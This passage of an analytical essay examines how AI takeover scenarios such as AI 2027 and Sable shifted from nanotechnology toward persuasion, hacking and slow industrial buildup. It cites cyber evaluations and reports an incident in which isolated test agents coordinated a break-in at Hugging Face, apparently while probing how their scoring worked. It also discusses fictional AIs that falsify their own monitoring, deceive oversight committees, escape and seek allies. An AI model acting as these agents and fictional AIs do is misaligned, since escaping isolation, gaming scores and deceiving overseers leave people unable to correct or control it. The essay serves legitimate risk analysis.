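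The dispute is less reassuring about how quickly a government can remove an AI. The removal was planned to take about seven months from the order in February. In *AI 2027*, humans probably have less than three months after the committee's vote to change their minds. A government could presumably cut off an AI far faster in an emergency than when replacing a supplier, but it would then have to manage without the AI's work until it found a substitute.

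The Pentagon had substitutes for Claude. It already had Gemini, and it added ChatGPT and Grok while it was removing Claude, partly to avoid being locked in to one supplier. The governments that switch off Agent-4 in the scenario with competing AIs also have substitutes. Replacing one AI with another doesn't show that a government could do without AI.

The officials dropped Claude because its maker wouldn't let it do certain things. Agent-5 would never have given them this reason, because it offers the military whatever it asks for and more. The appeals judges did accept that a supplier might secretly or openly shape a model's behaviour against its customer's wishes. That kind of suspicion fits a takeover story, but the judges directed it at the company. If the model had goals that its maker didn't know about, questioning the company wouldn't reveal them.

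### Hacking is more believable than it was

AI became much better at hacking in 2025 and 2026, yet *AI 2027* and some other stories from those years gave hacking a smaller part. This counts against the idea that writers follow real developments in AI.

AISI has tested this with a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model averaged 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

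A month later, a newer version of the same model finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. In three of ten, it also finished a second simulated network, which no model had done before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first network in three of ten attempts. These results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which also measures how long a hacking task, timed by how long it takes a human, models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, a rate that would nearly triple it in a year. By February 2026, AISI had lowered the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which would multiply the length by almost six in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then considerably exceeded both trends.

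AISI cautions that its estimates for the best models are very uncertain, because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. It also limits how much text a model can produce on each task to keep results comparable over time, which makes the models look weaker than they are.

The simulated networks are easier than real ones in other ways. The model starts with access to the network, there are no human defenders, and the model loses nothing by setting off an alarm. The last difference matters most for *AI 2027*'s argument. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that Agent-4 could get out but think somebody would eventually notice, and AISI's networks don't test whether anybody would.

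Tests on real products suggest that the progress extends beyond artificial networks. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyberattack abilities, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra security tasks on current commercial software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy tasks and 30% of the medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests don't include a security team trying to catch the attacker, either.

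### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents faced real defenders when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other people to download. OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities at the time. METR, a research non-profit, investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and that about 700 joined the attack.

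The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. People did notice, as *AI 2027* would predict, but the victim noticed before the developer. Those extra days would have been useful to an AI planning an escape.

METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to gain lasting power. A patient schemer wouldn't have risked exposure for something so minor. This is a gap in the footnote's argument, which applies only to an AI that weighs risks and benefits over years. A less careful AI might break out for a trivial reason long before a careful one exists. A story could therefore include an early break-in, followed by a more careful AI that has read about it and avoids the same mistake.

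The consequences are harder to reconcile with the footnote. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. On 31 August, six weeks after OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents, the Defense Department made ChatGPT available to more than three million people. The rollout had little to do with the attack, since the department had made its agreement with OpenAI the year before, and a chat assistant for unclassified paperwork is very different from hundreds of agents in a hacking test. But if this is roughly what happens when a developer's AI is caught breaking into another company, the second of Kokotajlo and Lifland's doubts looks stronger than it did in 2025. In the table above, a milder punishment was enough to make escape the better choice.

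It also makes one detail of the plot less plausible. Agent-5's committee trusts it partly because nothing bad has happened since the vote. A real committee in 2027 would remember at least one bad incident, so Agent-5 would need a better argument than a clean record, though the Pentagon's decision suggests that the argument might not have to be much better.

### Breaking in and staying in charge

Defenders of the newer plots can reply that breaking into a computer system is not enough to control a country. An intruder has access only until the owner finds and removes it. It also needs electricity, new chips and somewhere to run, which the owners of power stations and data centres can cut off. An AI that people want to keep doesn't have this problem, because they pay for what it needs.

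Officials in *AI 2027* take a similar view when they plan for an AI that escapes. They worry less about what it could do alone than about what it could do with one of America's enemies. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare this to Hernán Cortés, who fled the Aztec capital, made allies of rival cities and returned to destroy it with an army made up mostly of their soldiers. He needed those allies no matter how good he was at escaping. Agent-4 finds such allies in the later scenario, but even with their help and its skill at hacking, it estimates only a 10% chance of taking over.

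The reply doesn't work for every plot, though. When people try to shut down Clippy's network, they hurt themselves more than they hurt Clippy. U3 secretly controls its company's computers for months, and the company unknowingly keeps paying the electricity bill. An intruder can keep its access until someone discovers it, and an AI that can change what its owners see may be able to prevent that indefinitely. In that case hacking gives the AI lasting control because people continue to trust the reports on their screens, which the AI now writes.

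Better hacking can therefore help an AI that stays inside a company as well as one that escapes. It can falsify its own monitoring more easily, and its skill gives people a reason to put it in charge of security. The British agency responsible for cyber defence has published advice on using AI models to find weaknesses. As attackers get better AI, a company that refuses to use it for defence takes a growing risk. The 2026 results count against the view that writers dropped hacking because it seemed implausible. They are much easier to reconcile with *AI 2027*. In April 2025, it predicted that by early 2026 AI would match a top professional team on hacking tasks that took the team four hours, yet in its story Agent-4 stays inside the company.

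Takeover stories may also have returned to hacking before the 2026 evidence for it appeared. AI Futures Project's early 2026 scenario with competing AIs relies more on hacking than *AI 2027* does, and includes an exchange of cyberattacks between the United States and the countries that host Agent-4. It came out before Mythos Preview finished AISI's simulated network and before anyone broke into Hugging Face, so neither event can have prompted it. It also gives persuasion a larger role than *AI 2027* does, so a story can include more hacking without relying less on persuasion.

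By early October 2026, writers had had less than three months to respond to the Hugging Face break-in, which is little time for a scenario that takes many drafts. Someone who starts one now has to decide whether the company using the AI would stop using it after such an incident. If the company would, the AI has to hide or find allies, and the writer has to include hacking again. If the company would only pause its use for two weeks, the AI can break in somewhere, get caught and still be in use the following month.

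## Which explanation fits the dates and the plots

A fourth explanation is that the AIs in recent stories need people for longer. In Yudkowsky's 2008 story, the AI needs human help for about a week, so fooling one person can be enough. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, more than 130 weeks pass between Agent-5's start at OpenBrain and the release of the biological weapons, and an AI that needs people for that long has to keep a great many of them cooperating. Writers may give persuasion more room simply because they now assume a slower takeoff, in which humans hold power for longer.

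Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that the people an AI depends on turn against it. The risk is about half a percent over a week, but about 47% over 31 months. To get the 31-month risk down to 10%, the AI would have to cut the monthly risk to about a third of a percent, which it could hardly do without taking account of what people think of it.

### Fast minds and slow factories

AI capabilities advance very fast in *AI 2027*, from the first superhuman programmer to superintelligence in nine months, but humans still run the factories and armies. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander describes the result as a data centre full of superintelligences "in a world which is otherwise unchanged". Kokotajlo and Lifland say Agent-5 is patient partly because humans still lead in physical capabilities and have nuclear weapons, which would make a coup risky.

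Alexander expects superintelligences to ask humans for money, government support and factories. He thinks investors would provide the money and the government would help out of fear of China. He adds that politics is a trainable skill, so AIs that are better than humans at every trainable skill should usually get what they want. A misaligned AI would want its own industry so that it could kill everyone "without the lights going out".

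*AI 2027* bases the pace of this industry on ordinary factories. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that a car factory in Shanghai makes about 750,000 cars a year at roughly two tons each, and that together these cars probably weigh more than the factory. Alexander cites Willow Run, a bomber factory that the American government asked Ford to build during the Second World War. Three years after the request, it was producing a bomber every hour. The scenario assumes that superintelligences could manage a similar conversion in one year, which Alexander doubts. If he is right, Agent-5 would have to keep people's trust for longer than it does in the story.

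If Anyone Builds It says that Sable's story was deliberately slowed down, because going too quickly would have made it feel less plausible. Most of Sable's friendships, bribes and cults occur in a phase the story could have skipped.

This explanation also fits an older story that the others don't fit well. Prometheus, the AI in Tegmark's 2017 book, spends at least a year earning viewers' trust before it tries to change their votes. The book came out five years before ChatGPT, so chat assistants can't be the reason it uses persuasion. Clippy takes over in about a week, and nobody in that story gives it lasting authority.

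But a long wait only means that the AI needs cooperation, which it could get with wages, threats or a disease that only it can treat, as well as with persuasion. U3 has about two years and spends them on sabotage, war and pathogens. The explanation also leaves open why writers began to assume a long wait. They may have given up nanotechnology because they doubted the physics, which would leave the AI with factories that take months or years to build.

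### Putting officials at the table

The team behind *AI 2027* also simulated the future in tabletop exercises. They ran about 25 according to the scenario's website, or about 30 according to Lifland in the podcast interview *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025). People who had worked in government sometimes played the US government, technical experts often played the AIs, and one player ran the leading company. Kokotajlo said the team held the exercises "basically for ourselves to give us ideas for how to write the story".

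The exercises influenced the plot, by Kokotajlo's account. He doesn't say they made it more political, but there are reasons to suspect they did.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI in a later session, held after *AI 2027* came out. The dozen people at the table included players for the President and his chief of staff, and one man who represented the entire AI safety community. Each round took 30 minutes and covered a few months. A dice roll determined that Adler's AI would value its own survival above humanity's good. He says his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's would be.

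A human player can't invent a working nanomachine and can only ask the facilitator to rule that he has one. But he can try to persuade the President, because another player at the table has that role. Nobody plays the stranger who mixes proteins in a beaker. A game like this also gives officials something to decide in every round, so a writer who uses it for ideas will probably end up with many scenes about officials.

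The choice of roles can determine even more than that. In exercises run by RAND, an American research organisation, participants play senior members of the National Security Council and recommend a response to the President, so every run has to include a committee meeting, whatever the AI is doing.

Parts of this explanation are open to doubt. A player can also announce a cyberattack or start a war, and Kokotajlo said that events in the scenario could easily have led to war instead of a deal. A real takeover might also be political, in which case the games helped the writers notice something true. One test would be to run the same exercise with factory managers and laboratory staff in place of the officials. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues have studied 43 games of a similar exercise, Intelligence Rising, with almost 200 hours of play. But its players represent governments and AI developers,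 so it can't show what happens without those roles.

The way the team wrote the scenario may have had a similar effect. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped everything and started again. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Jasmine Sun about an earlier exercise in which he and some others wrote dated timelines of the future, while the rest described a day in somebody's life, such as a woman in 2035 talking to her AI husband. A story about one day can leave out how the world got there, but someone who has to account for every month must keep explaining why nobody has switched the AI off.

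### What came before what

An event can't have influenced a story that was already finished, which rules out some of the evidence for the other explanations.

| Date | Event | Could it have influenced *AI 2027*? |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Moriarty criticises plans for diamond nanofactories | Yes, but nanotechnology stories continued for 18 years |
| 2020–2021 | Kokotajlo writes about persuasion tools and a divided internet | Yes |
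| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Yes |
| 2023 | GPT-4 lies to a TaskRabbit worker; Sharma and colleagues study sycophancy | Yes |
| January 2024 | The *AI 2027* team starts writing | – |
| Late summer 2024 | Researchers recruit voters for the American election experiment | Only if the team heard early results |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* comes out, and OpenAI releases the flattering GPT-4o update later that month | No |
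| Later in 2025 | Hackenburg's team reports on nearly 77,000 participants | No |
| September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares publish Sable's story | No |
| 2026 | AI out-persuades elite debaters, and OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | No |

The GPT-4o episode and the large persuasion experiments therefore can't explain Agent-5 or Kokotajlo's interest in persuasion in 2020, but they could explain why readers later found Agent-5 believable.

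Kokotajlo and Lifland did know about earlier research on sycophancy, but they used it for an AI that isn't plotting against anyone. When Agent-3 agrees with whatever its user thinks about politics, they cite a paper with examples of real models doing this.

Kokotajlo's early interest in persuasion doesn't fully explain the plot of *AI 2027* either. In his 2021 story, companies, parties and governments use AI to persuade people. In *AI 2027*, the AI persuades people for its own ends, from inside the company that built it. ChatGPT's release between the two stories could explain the change, but so could Kokotajlo's work at OpenAI in the same period. The scenario's introduction lists "experience at OpenAI" among its sources. Watching an AI company make decisions may have helped him imagine an AI taking part in them. The dates allow this explanation, but it is a guess about his thinking.

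Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out almost five months after the GPT-4o update. Since books take months to edit and print, they had probably written most of Sable's story before the update. Recent developments could more easily have influenced the later scenario from AI Futures Project. Its author says it has several closely matched companies because the race looked that way at the start of 2026. So the group does change its plots to match the news, and by 2026 it could have read the first big persuasion experiments. But the reason it gives for this change is the number of companies.

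### Leaders before the public

In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 wins over the Oversight Committee in November 2027 and senior officials in December. Ordinary people can't use it until mid-2028, when humans have probably already lost their last chance to keep control. If writers had turned to persuasion because chatbots reach so many people, we would expect their AIs to win over the public first and use its support to pressure leaders.

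The public gets a powerful chatbot earlier, in July 2027, when OpenBrain releases a cheaper model called Agent-3-mini. 10% of Americans, mostly young people, consider an AI a close friend, but these friendships don't help OpenBrain much. Only 25% of the public approves of the company, and 60% disapproves. After the safety memo leaks in October, there is a huge backlash, and many members of Congress want to stop AI altogether. When China offers major concessions in return for a pause, most Americans favour negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop while America is winning, and he sides with them.

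So in this plot the AI needs to persuade a few people in charge while most of the public objects. Working on the scenario led Alexander to think that if AI develops this fast in real life, there will be no time for a popular campaign or new laws, and the outcome will depend on a few people inside the companies. The fast takeoff in intelligence therefore helps to explain whom Agent-5 persuades, and the slow factories explain why it has to keep them persuaded.

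Chat assistants may still have influenced the scenario's details, even though its plot doesn't depend on a mass audience. Officials reach Agent-5 through an ordinary chatbot interface with video calls added, and they enjoy its company. A writer who used a chatbot every day could have taken both details from experience.

Sable fits the mass-audience explanation much better, because it wins over ordinary people before any government relies on it. The explanation hardly applies to U3, which deceives governments without becoming popular with anyone.

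### What took over nanotechnology's work

Nanotechnology supplied both the weapon and the workforce in Yudkowsky's older plots, and each explanation leads one to expect something different in its place.

| Explanation | Expected replacement | *AI 2027* | Sable | U3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers avoid disputed physics | Diseases, drones, hacking and other technology that exists or nearly does | Mostly | Partly, since molecular machines return at the end | Mostly, apart from mirror life |
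| Chat assistants reach and please many people | Mass persuasion and emotional attachment | Little | Yes, for its helpers | No |
| AI already works inside organisations | Authority that people grant because the AI does good work | Yes | Partly | Only at first |
| Factories take time to build | Anything that keeps people working until robots can replace them | Yes | Yes, mainly through illness | Partly |

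Doubts about the physics best explain the choice of weapons. All three stories use engineered diseases, which neither chatbots nor office work would lead a writer to choose. In Sable's story, the disease only weakens humanity, and the survivors die later, once Sable is superintelligent. But doubts about the physics can't explain why hacking plays such a small part in *AI 2027*. Alexander expects hacking to be one of the first AI skills that matters to governments, partly because it needs no laboratory supplies, so he plainly didn't consider it too unrealistic to include.

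Slow factories explain why the AI needs human workers, but not how it gets them to cooperate. In *AI 2027*, they cooperate because the AI is good at its job and pays well. Sable's pandemic leaves people no good alternative to cooperating. U3 has human collaborators at its hidden bases, but it doesn't need society as a whole to keep running, so it can let society collapse. *AI 2027* is the only story in which the AI gets most of what it needs by doing useful work, as the workplace explanation predicts.

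### How the explanations rank for each story

Slow factories are the best explanation for *AI 2027*, and AI at work is a close second. If Agent-5 could replace human workers in a week, hardly anyone would need to keep trusting it after November 2027. But if it weren't already working for the company and the government, it would need another way to get cooperation, and the plot might look more like U3's. In the writers' summary, which gives both reasons, people voluntarily give autonomy to AIs that seem to share their goals, and all appears to go well until the AIs have enough "hard power" to push humanity aside.

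The wish to avoid far-fetched technology ranks third among the explanations. Alexander wrote in a review on Astral Codex Ten that he agreed to work with the team because they had found a way to tell stories about superintelligence that didn't sound like "bad sci-fi". He wanted stories closer to *The Martian* than to *Star Wars*. No one else on the team comes closer to stating this motive, but his complaint was about the storytelling rather than the plausibility of the technology. He also dislikes Sable's cryptocurrency thefts, bioweapons and AI boyfriends, which all use technology that exists or could plausibly exist soon. The chat assistant explanation ranks last, because the dates count against it and because Agent-5 wins over leaders before the public.

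The slower pace is by far the strongest explanation for Sable, because its authors say they chose it deliberately. The ranking of the other explanations is only an inference from the plot.

 

Chat assistants come second, because Sable finds many of its helpers among people who grow attached to it. AI at work comes third. Companies run Sable on their networks, but humanity hands it every suitable chip only after a pandemic. Alexander thinks this is a mistake in the story, because real people would put an AI in charge of the economy without the hacking and disease that Sable uses to gain that power. He believes Yudkowsky and Soares are still answering critics from around 2005, who said that people would never be that careless. This is only one reviewer's view, though he has argued with them about AI before. Disputed physics comes last, since Yudkowsky and Soares kept the molecular machines.

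The order is different again for U3. Its plot best fits a preference for existing technology. AI at work comes second, because U3 starts by automating its developer's research. Slow factories come third and chat assistants last. This ranking is the least certain of the three because it rests only on the story's events.

### Reasons about readers and reasons about the world

Yudkowsky and Soares call the story they chose "more plausible, and thus less realistic" in their explanation of its setup on If Anyone Builds It. They expect the real future to be full of strange details that would confuse readers and strain their belief. As an example of sudden change, they mention the morning in August 1945 when people woke to news of the atomic bomb. Sable's slow expansion is therefore no evidence that a real AI would expand slowly.

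The same is true of persuasion. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a real takeover would depend mainly on trust. If a writer would tell a story about trust 80% of the time whether or not that was true, because readers like such stories, the reader should stay at 30%. If the writer would tell the story 80% of the time when a real takeover would depend mainly on trust, but only 40% of the time when it wouldn't, the reader should move to about 46%, because the writer's choice then depends partly on what a real takeover would be like.

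One way to separate the two kinds of reason is to ask whether a reason would still matter if nobody read the story. Alexander's wish to avoid bad science fiction would not matter without readers. Agent-5 would still have to worry about nuclear weapons, and car factories would still take time to build, and a critic can check both because they are claims about the world.

A plot can also differ from its writers' beliefs. *AI 2027* leaves out superpersuasion, but Alexander reports that the team argued about whether to include it, because people get very worked up about the subject, and weakly predicted that it is possible. Alexander argues that if humans had reached a natural limit on charisma, many people would be bunched just below it, but the most charismatic people are rare outliers, like the fastest runners. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show how much further persuasion could go, or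 that a wary general would give in to it.

Even the same team doesn't always write for the same purpose. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo stresses that *AI 2040: Plan A*, a newer work from his group, is a proposal and not a prediction. Its plot shows what he would like governments to do, which may be very different from what he expects them to do.
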